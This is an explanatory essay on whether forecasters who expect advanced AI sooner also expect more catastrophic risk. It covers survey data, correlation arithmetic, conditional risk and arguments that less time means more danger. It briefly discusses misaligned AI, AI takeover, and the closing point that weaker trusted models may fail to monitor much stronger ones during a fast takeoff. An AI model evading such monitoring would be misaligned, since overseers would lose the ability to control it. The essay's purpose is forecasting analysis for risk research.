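# Do forecasters who expect advanced AI sooner also expect more catastrophic risk from it?

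## Timeline estimates, risk estimates and how to read a correlation between them

A timeline estimate is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level, usually the year by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of doing so. A risk estimate is a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Surveys, forecasting tournaments and individual researchers have produced many pairs of these estimates since the mid-2010s, and the pairs can give the impression that the people who expect advanced AI soonest also fear it most. If that is right, the correlation could be among individuals or among the groups they belong to. It could come from the arithmetic of the questions, from a belief that developing AI quickly is dangerous, or from a general outlook that affects both answers.

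### What the two numbers measure

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled generalist forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert (the one in the middle when all the answers are ordered) gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100, and 2050 as the middle year if it does. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economic tasks, but every study needs a more exact definition. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

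The 2050 median assumes that AGI comes this century. An expert who gives that an 80% chance therefore puts about 40% on AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and reaches 50% some years later, around 2057 by linear interpolation between the panel's median date and its 75% date of 2065.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Many of them answered questions about a more demanding threshold, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Other respondents considered the full automation of all occupations, which sounds nearly the same, but their 50% date was 2116. Respondents who named a year for a fixed probability put HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34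 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. When two published timelines differ by decades, the wording of the questions may therefore explain more of the gap than any disagreement about AI.

Grace and colleagues asked 655 of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 14.4%. Expecting AGI is different from expecting a catastrophe, and 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

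Other studies set a much lower bar for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn out catastrophic if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. Those estimates are higher than the researchers' 5%, but the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of the people alive, about 800 million, within five years. The median LEAP expert gave that a 1% chance by 2030 even if AI progress is rapid. Because the definitions differ so much, the two groups of experts may not disagree.

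Some questions cover only misalignment risk, the risk from AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and leave out deliberate misuse by people. When Grace and colleagues asked a separate subset of respondents about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. This was twice the figure for AI advances of any kind, even though the narrower risk cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

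There is one more distinction to make, and much of the later argument turns on it. Unconditional risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe by a stated date, whether or not AGI arrives by then. Conditional risk is the probability of a catastrophe given that AGI arrives, or given that it arrives in a stated period. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe in question, then:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100)

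A forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it arrives has an unconditional risk of 8%. So does a forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance and puts the conditional risk at 20%, even though the second forecaster thinks AGI would be twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

Respondents do not follow this arithmetic very well. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9% when told to assume that HLMI will exist. They gave extinction or disempowerment from AI a mean of 16.2% when asked with no such assumption and no deadline, though the assumption should if anything raise the estimate. The 9% may be lower partly because respondents to that question had to spread 100% over a range of outcomes from very good to very bad.

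### Who makes the forecasts

Machine-learning researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues point out that they have no known special skill at forecasting, and only 15% of those contacted took part. AI safety specialists have usually thought longest about the risk, but they are also the group most likely to show a selection effect, in which the people sampled differ systematically from those left out. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away, or harmless, has little reason to make a career of AI safety.

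A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Good Judgment Inc. keeps a pool of them and, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), adds top performers from its public forecasting site. Studies often compare superforecasters with domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of a risk area such as AI.

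The record so far doesn't clearly favor superforecasters or experts, and it doesn't test either group's estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters look worse on AI progress alone. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over 18 months more than AI experts did, though the experts underestimated it too.

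### What a correlation coefficient measures

The correlation coefficient, r, is a number from −1 to +1 for how closely two answers move together. Here are five invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Year with a 50% chance of AGI | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 30% |
| B | 2035 | 10% |
| C | 2040 | 20% |
| D | 2045 | 5% |
| E | 2050 | 10% |

The average year is 2040 and the average risk is 15%. A's estimates are ten years earlier and 15 points higher than average, so A contributes −10 × 15 = −150. B's are five years earlier and five points lower, so B contributes +25. C contributes nothing, and D and E contribute −50 each, for a total of −225. Dividing this total by the square root of 250 × 400 puts it on the scale from −1 to +1 and gives r = −0.71. Here 250 is the sum of the squared distances from the average year, and 400 is the same sum for risk.

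When forecasters give their timelines as arrival years, a negative correlation (r) between those years and their risk estimates means that people who expect AGI sooner tend to expect more risk. If a study instead recorded each person's probability of AGI by 2040, the same pattern would appear as a positive r.

Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the two answers have in common. In the example, the best straight line through the five points predicts each person's risk estimate from their year. The squared distances of the risk estimates from their average added up to 400, and their squared distances from the line add up to 197.5. The line therefore accounts for 51% of the variation, which matches 0.71 squared, up to rounding. Weak correlations become much smaller when squared, so an r of −0.25 leaves about 94% of the variation in risk estimates with no linear connection to timelines.

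The correlation coefficient r does not measure how large the risk estimates are. If every risk in the table were divided by ten, so that A's estimate was 3% and D's was 0.5%, r would still be −0.71. In a small sample, one person can also change r substantially. Without A, it weakens from −0.71 to −0.31. Noise in the answers, including noise from wording, generally moves r toward zero, so when a survey finds a weak correlation, the correlation between people's actual beliefs may be stronger.

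### Four relations that look alike

The claim that short timelines go with high risk can describe any of four relationships, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

A forecaster may believe that AGI in 2030 would be more dangerous than AGI in 2060, whatever date she thinks likely. This is one person's comparison of two conditional risks. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to measuring it in May and June 2026, when LEAP's experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under different scenarios. The median was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed raises risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. The scenarios specify the pace of progress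 to 2030 but not the date of AGI, so the slow one includes worlds where AGI never arrives, which may explain some of the gap.

The r in the table measures how timelines and risk estimates are related across people, which can be the opposite of how they are related in each person's own beliefs. Suppose Ann expects AGI early and puts the risk at 2% if it is early and 1% if it is late. Ben expects it late and puts the risk at 40% if it is early and 20% if it is late. Both think early arrival doubles the risk, but Ann, who has the shorter timeline, has a much lower overall risk estimate.

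Timelines and risk estimates can also be correlated across group medians. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In the panel's next survey, the institute asked for the probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Across the three groups, the correlation between median year and median probability rounds to −1.00. But three medians cannot show whether, among the experts, those with shorter timelines expect more harm, and the groups differ in many ways besides timelines. A high estimate of harm also doesn't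 necessarily mean pessimism about AI overall, since the superforecasters were also the group most likely to expect its overall effect on the United States to be positive.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Among the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, whose pooled date for HLMI was 2047, 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. As before, the group that expected HLMI sooner was more worried, and a selection effect could explain the difference.

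Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the researcher survey, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The median answers to the two repeated extinction questions stayed at 5% and 10%, and the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. This is weak evidence against the idea that shorter timelines push risk estimates up. The second survey had about four times as many participants, so most of them had not answered the first, and the totals don't show whether any individual's views changed.

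### Why the cause of the correlation matters

If the arrival date of AGI itself affects the risk, then news about timelines should change risk estimates by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will come, and puts the risk at 20% if it arrives before 2035 and 10% if it arrives later. If she gives the early date a 30% chance, her overall risk estimate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. If a new result then persuades her that the early date has a 70% chance, her estimate rises to 17%, which is a fairly small change given how much her timeline has moved. Forecasting researchers call a question a crux if its answer would substantially change a person's risk estimate. The arrival date is at best a minor crux for her, but it would matter far more to someone whose two conditional estimates were 60% and 5%.

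Alternatively, a general outlook, such as trust in theoretical argument or an expectation of slow change, may shape both the timeline and the risk estimate. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society rest less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about history and how technology develops. They treat harm as a separate question, but note that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns of extinction, has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed." This is only an anecdote, but if something similar is true of many forecasters, one who reports AGI by 2030 and a 40% risk has not supplied two independent pieces of evidence that AI is a pressing danger. Both figures would depend on the same outlook, and a hundred like-minded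 colleagues with similar estimates would add less evidence than a hundred independent forecasters.

Short timelines and high risk estimates could both come from a specific belief about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, rather than from an anxious temperament. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research sharply may for that reason expect advanced AI to arrive early and leave little time to correct mistakes. This belief can be tested, and if forecasts of progress based on it come true, that is a reason to take the risk estimates based on it more seriously too. Correct forecasts that came only from an anxious temperament would not give us that reason.

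Such tests were under way in late 2026. In the spring, the median LEAP expert still expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were forecasting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

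## The part of the correlation that is arithmetic

To estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, a forecaster has to judge whether AGI will exist by then. If she thinks it probably won't, her estimate will be low even if she considers AGI extremely dangerous. A survey that asks about risk by a fixed date will therefore tend to find that forecasters with shorter timelines give higher risk estimates, even if they all agree about how dangerous AGI is.

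### How a deadline brings the timeline in

The formula in the previous section multiplied one chance of AGI by one conditional risk. A forecaster who thinks the danger depends on the arrival date can split the years before the deadline, T, into periods and add up what each contributes:

P(catastrophe by T) = Σ P(AGI arrives in period i) × P(catastrophe by T, given arrival in period i)

The sum covers every period before T. Each term multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in that period, which comes from the forecaster's timeline, by the conditional risk, which comes from her view of the danger. Periods after T add nothing to the sum, however dangerous she thinks AGI would be by then.

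Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, did this sum with five arrival periods, the last of them open-ended, and got a total risk of 50.45%. If only catastrophes by 2060 counted, the same forecasts would have given at most 33.35%, because he put a 38% chance on AGI arriving later.

The deadline also affects the conditional risks, since a catastrophe has to happen before T to count. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the deadline is 2050, only catastrophes in those five years count. In a model by TD_Pilditch, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AGI is 5.32% by 2070 if AGI exists by that year, and 11.22% by 2100. This effect is smaller if the danger comes soon after AGI arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats superintelligence as a "step risk", which spikes around a single event, unlike a "state risk" such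 as an asteroid strike, which builds up every year. The examples below assume an extreme step risk, in which any catastrophe follows AGI immediately.

### Forecasters who agree about the danger

Suppose two forecasters both think AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. One gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and the other gives it 30%. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2050 are then 18% and 6%, so the first looks three times as worried about AGI, although they agree on how dangerous it would be. They appear below as V and Z, with three others who also put the conditional risk at 20%.

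| Forecaster | Year with a 50% chance of AGI | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Risk by 2050 | Chance of AGI by 2100 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2030 | 90% | 18% | 100% | 20% |
| W | 2035 | 75% | 15% | 95% | 19% |
| X | 2045 | 60% | 12% | 90% | 18% |
| Y | 2055 | 45% | 9% | 85% | 17% |
| Z | 2070 | 30% | 6% | 80% | 16% |

For the risk by 2050, the calculation from the previous section gives r = −300 / √(1,030 × 90) = −0.99. This is a nearly perfect negative correlation, even though everyone in the group agrees on how dangerous AGI is.

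Statisticians call this kind of overlap between two variables mathematical coupling. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* describes a case from 1897, when Karl Pearson took three random quantities with the same relative spread and showed that dividing two of them by the third produces ratios that correlate at about 0.5. V has more reason than Z to expect a catastrophe by 2050, so the correlation in the table isn't a mistake, but it doesn't show whether people with short timelines think AGI itself is more dangerous.

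Moving the deadline to 2100 narrows the range of risk estimates from 12 percentage points to 4. But r is still −0.99, because it doesn't depend on how large the differences are. If there is no deadline and all five forecasters are sure that AGI will come eventually, they all answer 20%, and r is undefined because their answers don't vary.

Real forecasters also disagree about the danger, and when they do, a later deadline weakens the correlation. The next table keeps the same timelines but gives the five forecasters different conditional risks, uncorrelated with their arrival years.

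| Forecaster | Year with a 50% chance of AGI | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Risk with no deadline (the conditional risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2030 | 9.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| W | 2035 | 22.5% | 28.5% | 30% |
| X | 2045 | 15.0% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Y | 2055 | 6.8% | 12.8% | 15% |
| Z | 2070 | 6.0% | 16.0% | 20% |
| **r with the year** | | **−0.59** | **−0.18** | **0** |

V now has the shortest timeline and the least fear of AGI, but r for the 2050 question is still −0.59. By 2100, the forecasters' probabilities of AGI are so similar that most of the differences in their risk estimates come from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be.

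Real forecasts show traces of the same effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median risk by 2030 was about 12 times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress (1% against 0.08%). It was five times as high by 2050 (5% against 1%) and by 2100. An AI that is only a capable assistant in 2030 is unlikely to cause such a catastrophe that year, but by 2050 even the slow scenario leaves two decades for stronger systems to appear. The fivefold difference in 2100 is harder to explain by the deadline. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also found that a group worried about AI and a group of skeptics disagreed less over longer horizons.

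A deadline a century away may hardly change risk estimates. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean risk was 14.4% within 100 years and 16.2% without a time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median without the limit as 5%, the same as with it.

Arithmetic also can't explain very large disagreements unless the timelines are very far apart. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 11 experts worried about AI and eight skeptical superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning a population below 5,000. The experts averaged 16.8% and the superforecasters 0.25%. Even if the experts were certain of AGI by 2100, a superforecaster who shared their view of the danger would have to put the chance of AGI by then at only about 1.5% to reach 0.25%. Carlsmith (2023) reports in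 *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that superforecasters in a separate project gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070. Most of the gap between the experts and the skeptics therefore probably comes from disagreement about what AGI would do.

### The ceiling

If a catastrophe requires AGI, its probability by a given date can't exceed the probability of AGI by that date. Z gives AGI a 30% chance by 2050, so she can't consistently report a risk above 30% for 2050, even if she is certain that AGI would kill everyone. V could report up to 90%. On a chart of risk against arrival year, the corner for late arrival and high risk has to be empty.

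The ceiling mostly affects pessimists. If V and Z both put the conditional risk at 90%, they would report 81% and 27% for 2050, a difference of 54 points. At a conditional risk of 1%, they would report 0.9% and 0.3%. Because r is sensitive to extreme answers, a few pessimists can produce much of the correlation in a survey where most people see little danger.

McCaslin and colleagues wanted interviewees from all four combinations of short or long timelines and high or low risk, with 30 years and 10% as the dividing lines. Their expert sample leaned toward short timelines and high risk. They didn't ask for timelines directly, but interviewees' answers suggested that shorter timelines went with higher risk. Some of that link could be arithmetic, since the risk question had a deadline of 2100, but someone who expected AGI in 2060 could easily still have put the risk above 10%.

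The probability of AGI does not cap the probability of harms that weaker systems can cause. For example, a forecaster could, without contradiction, give a 70% chance by 2050 to the event in the LEAP question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a much lower chance to AGI by the same date.

### Asking about the danger separately

The simplest way to remove the artificial correlation is to ask a conditional question: how likely is a catastrophe if AGI arrives? All five forecasters in the first table would answer 20%. The catastrophe needs a late deadline of its own, or no deadline, because otherwise people who expect AGI just before the cutoff will still give lower answers. The superforecasters in Carlsmith's account answered a question of this type, putting the risk of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 6% by 2200, given AGI by 2070. That leaves at least 130 years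 for the catastrophe to occur. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included conditional questions.

McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled at first to give logically consistent conditional forecasts. For example, a forecaster might put extinction by 2100 at 1%, give some warning event a 20% chance, and put extinction at 10% if the event happens. Those last two figures imply a 2% chance of both the event and extinction, which is more than her 1% for extinction overall. The survey software checked for this error, known as the conjunction fallacy, and prompted people to revise their answers.

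Such errors are common outside AI forecasting. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* cites an experiment in which the conditional probabilities of two outcomes, exactly one of which had to be true, added up to 0.916 on average instead of 1. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people estimate probabilities from small mental samples, which would make some incoherence normal. Noise in the answers pulls a correlation toward zero, so if the link between timelines and risk weakens when researchers switch to conditional questions, part of the drop may come from the extra noise.

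Forecasters asked to estimate the risk if AGI arrives by 2035 may also picture different scenarios. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 2% chance may have to imagine a sudden breakthrough, while someone who already expects it imagines current trends continuing. Their risk estimates could then differ because of their timelines, even if they would agree about any particular scenario.

A distant deadline avoids the difficulty of conditional reasoning, but there is little evidence that anyone can forecast that far ahead. McCaslin and colleagues note that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover horizons of two years or less. If the question has no deadline, timelines still affect the answers of people who doubt that AGI will ever exist, and respondents can choose their own deadlines. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that p(doom), the popular shorthand for the probability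 of an AI catastrophe, can mean death within 5 to 10 years, death within 80 to 200 years, or death shortly after AGI or superintelligence arrives.

Researchers can also ask forecasters separately for the chance of AGI and the risk if it comes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this design for the economy, asking for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and for economic forecasts under each scenario. Experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how fast it would come. Disagreement about catastrophe may not divide the same way, but researchers could use the same design to check.

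Both parts have to be probabilities of the right events. LEAP's average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's 2025 announcement, readers objected to treating this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute changed its wording. An expert could be sure that progress would be slower and still expect 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid", so multiplying that figure by a conditional risk would be meaningless.

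Splitting a forecast into steps can also distort it. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI divided the path to catastrophe into six premises. If a forecaster believes each of six steps is 90% likely but cautiously writes 80%, the product falls from 53% to 26%. With two steps it falls only from 81% to 64%, which is a reason to use few steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland argued that Carlsmith's breakdown biases estimates downward. Carlsmith acknowledged this concern in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, but replied that forecasters who leave a claim whole can overlook how many separate things have to be true.

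A group's median overall risk can differ from its median chance of AGI multiplied by its median conditional risk, even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. For example, three people might give AGI chances of 80%, 40% and 20%, with conditional risks of 10%, 30% and 5%. Their overall risks are 8%, 12% and 1%, with a median of 8%. But their median chance of AGI is 40% and their median conditional risk is 10%, which multiply to 4%. Carlsmith found a proportionally larger gap among the superforecasters who reviewed his report. Their median for all six premises being true was 1%, while their medians for the separate premises multiplied to about 0.2%. To avoid this, researchers have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median, which readers cannot do if they have only the published medians.

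## The argument that less time means more danger

Forecasters with short timelines might give higher answers even when a survey asks only about conditional risk, because they might think an early arrival is itself more dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed AI scenarios, gave the basic reason in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026). He said that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "gives society more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems".

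Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on governance lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe.
2. This work takes calendar time, which money and extra staff can't fully replace.
3. If AGI arrives early, researchers and governments will have done less of the work.
4. Nothing else about an early arrival makes up for the loss.

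If all four are true, a forecaster's conditional risk should fall as the assumed arrival date moves later. If it falls only slightly, this effect can't produce much of a correlation across forecasters.

### Whether safety work lowers the risk

Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, as Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that decisive evidence about how hard it is to control misaligned AGI can't exist until someone builds sufficiently capable systems, which is a reason to expect this gap to remain. Most current alignment techniques will probably work only up to some level of capability, so success with today's models is weak evidence about later ones.

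The premise also fails at both extremes of opinion. Someone who thinks ordinary precautions will be enough has little reason to think AGI would be more dangerous in 2030 than in 2060, and the same is true of someone who thinks no amount of research will help. The argument is strongest for people who think the problem is hard but solvable.

### Whether the work needs years

If a large enough budget could compress thirty years of safety research into three, advanced AI arriving early would add little danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares time with effort in a model of takeoff, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at each moment depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving, and accumulated safety knowledge scales that danger down. In the model,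 a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power without slowing down, the risk falls to 53.6%. If the labs instead follow a common rule that lengthens takeoff to 69 months, the risk falls to 4.1%.

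Much of this contrast comes from the assumptions. In the model, half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, the project's figure for a regime in which government caps each company's risk. The model is a consistent version of the argument, but it isn't independent evidence for it. In the model, the argument could also fail if safety research taught us nothing, because a slower takeoff could then raise the risk by exposing the world to dangerous systems for more months.

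There are more ordinary reasons to think time is hard to replace. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. On the 2027 timeline, they expect a shortage of skilled people rather than money, because new projects could not usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. They put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, at 10–25% a year. At that pace, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

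Preparation can partly make up for having less time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats AGI before 2030 as plausible and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they could put in place if it came that soon. The better these measures work, the less danger an early arrival adds, but they can draw only on existing research.

### McAleese's estimate of what a year is worth

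McAleese made an early attempt to quantify the argument in 2022. He asked whether delaying superintelligence by a year would raise or lower total existential risk, including risks unrelated to AI.

McAleese first estimated the risk if superintelligence had appeared in 2022. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from unaligned AI this century at 10%, but Ord assumed a serious effort to prevent it. McAleese thought the risk might be 90% or more with no alignment work at all. Some work had been done by 2022, so he settled on 50%.

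McAleese next estimated how fast the risk would fall. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, it should fall quickly and then level off. Growth in the field and better knowledge of which AI designs will matter would speed up the decline. He guessed that these effects roughly combine into a straight-line decline of one percentage point per year of alignment research. The risk would then be 42% in 2030 and 12% in 2060, and would reach zero in 2072.

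Delaying AI also leaves more time for other catastrophes. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese calculated that asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, roughly 300 times less than a year of alignment research removes. He was more worried about new technologies. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks add up to about 8% this century, close to his figure for AI. McAleese concluded that if these risks are larger than the AI risk, or growing, it might be safer to build superintelligence sooner and use it against them. But 8% spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so on these numbers waiting still reduces total risk as long as alignment research continues at close to its assumed pace.

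These competing dangers affect when we should want AGI, but not how dangerous it would be at a given date. Someone can want AGI soon because they fear engineered pandemics and still agree that early AGI carries more AI risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting if we consider only people now alive, most of whom will otherwise die within decades. Yet his models also assume that the risk falls as safety research advances.

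McAleese called his estimates very uncertain and thought that being right to within a factor of ten was good enough for comparing risks, but that is too imprecise for predicting a correlation. If risk falls by one percentage point for each year AGI is delayed, AGI in 2030 is 30 points riskier than AGI in 2060. At a tenth of that rate, the difference is only three points, which would be hard to detect in a survey.

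### What forecasters say about early and late arrival

Lifland started his forecasting thread in September 2022 because he knew of no survey on how AI risk depends on when advanced AI arrives. His own answer adds up as follows.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Risk of existential catastrophe if it does | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
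| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** |

Lifland's risk estimate depends only weakly on timelines because he thought extra time would help in only some of the worlds where things go well. He gave a 10% chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in which case timelines hardly matter. He gave another 20% to success mostly through hard technical work, where he expected time to help most. The last 20% was for technical work that succeeds with strong help from governance, including a slowdown. He leaned toward thinking later was better in this case too, because a longer wait would probably bring more warning signs, but he wasn't sure, since the leading developers might by then have no interest in alignment. If Lifland became certain that AGI would arrive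 between 2025 and 2030, and changed nothing else, his total risk estimate would rise only from about 50% to 60%.

Other readers entered their own estimates, and 35 people gave a figure for each of the four periods from 2025 onward, counting apparent duplicate accounts once. The thread also led to a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The Metaculus figures below are the community's estimates as of November 2025, and the question's last period ends in 2099.

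| Risk if AGI arrives in | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Eli Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Richard Korzekwa | 39% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| Katja Grace | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| Quintin Pope | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Median of 35 participants | 74% | 60% | 45% | 34% |
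| Metaculus community | 50% | 28% | 16% | 15% |

Almost all of the 35 participants thought AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived early, and only one gave a higher risk for AGI after 2060 than for AGI in 2025–2030. Both optimists and pessimists held this view. Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, put the risk three times as high for AGI in 2025–2030 as for AGI after 2060, a larger proportional difference than Kokotajlo gave.

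The participants disagreed much more about the overall level of danger. For AGI in the 2030s, their estimates ran from 3% to 92%. That 89-point range is more than twice the 40-point change in the median when the assumed arrival date moved by a few decades.

The sample was small and self-selected from online communities where concern about AI is common, so its risk estimates are weak evidence of expert opinion in general. How those estimates vary with timelines may be more informative, but people who join a thread about how timelines affect risk may be unusually inclined to think that timelines matter. Metaculus forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate here, because the question doesn't close until 2125 and no one would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction.

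### Takeoff speed and spare hardware

One reason AGI could be safer if it arrives early is that there could be a smaller hardware overhang. A hardware overhang is a stock of cheap, powerful computers that developers could use as soon as someone works out how to build AGI. The longer AGI takes, the cheaper hardware is likely to be. McAleese thought a large overhang would be dangerous because many more groups could afford to build superintelligence, including some with no money for a safety team.

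Leading companies could reduce the overhang by buying hardware early and staying at the limit of what is possible, but McAleese noted that this might also speed up AI and shorten the period it was meant to make safe. He preferred slower hardware progress. Gan's work on risk ceilings shows that spare computing power can also help. If computing power doubles every six months, a research path that would take half of a lab's computing power now would take an eighth if the lab started a year later, leaving the rest free for safety work. This calculation does not show whether a responsible lab or its rivals would use the spare computing power that way.

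Takeoff speed is harder to settle because two opposite effects link it to timelines. Commenters on Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022) briefly argue about them. The first effect comes from an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If we hold fixed how hard AGI is to build, a slow takeoff brings AGI sooner, because AI becomes useful for research well before AGI and speeds up the work. In a fast takeoff, AI contributes little until near the end, so AGI comes later. Short timelines would then go with slow takeoff, which would at least give people time to react.

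Kokotajlo accepted that this happens, but thought a second effect was stronger. People disagree about how much more AGI requires than current systems. The less it requires, the sooner it will arrive and the faster the takeoff will be, so short timelines would go with fast takeoff. Kokotajlo also recalled Christiano saying that AGI by 2030 would probably mean a very fast takeoff, so they may have disagreed less than other commenters assumed.

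Forethought agrees with Kokotajlo and adds another mechanism. AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improves fastest, and AI is likely to automate that improvement first, while factories take longest. An early takeoff would therefore come mostly from better software and be abrupt, while a later one would depend more on industrial production.

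A fast takeoff is dangerous for reasons besides leaving less time to think. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones. If each generation is far more capable than the last, the weaker models may be unable to do this. So if short timelines do lead to a fast takeoff, the argument that less time means more danger is stronger.

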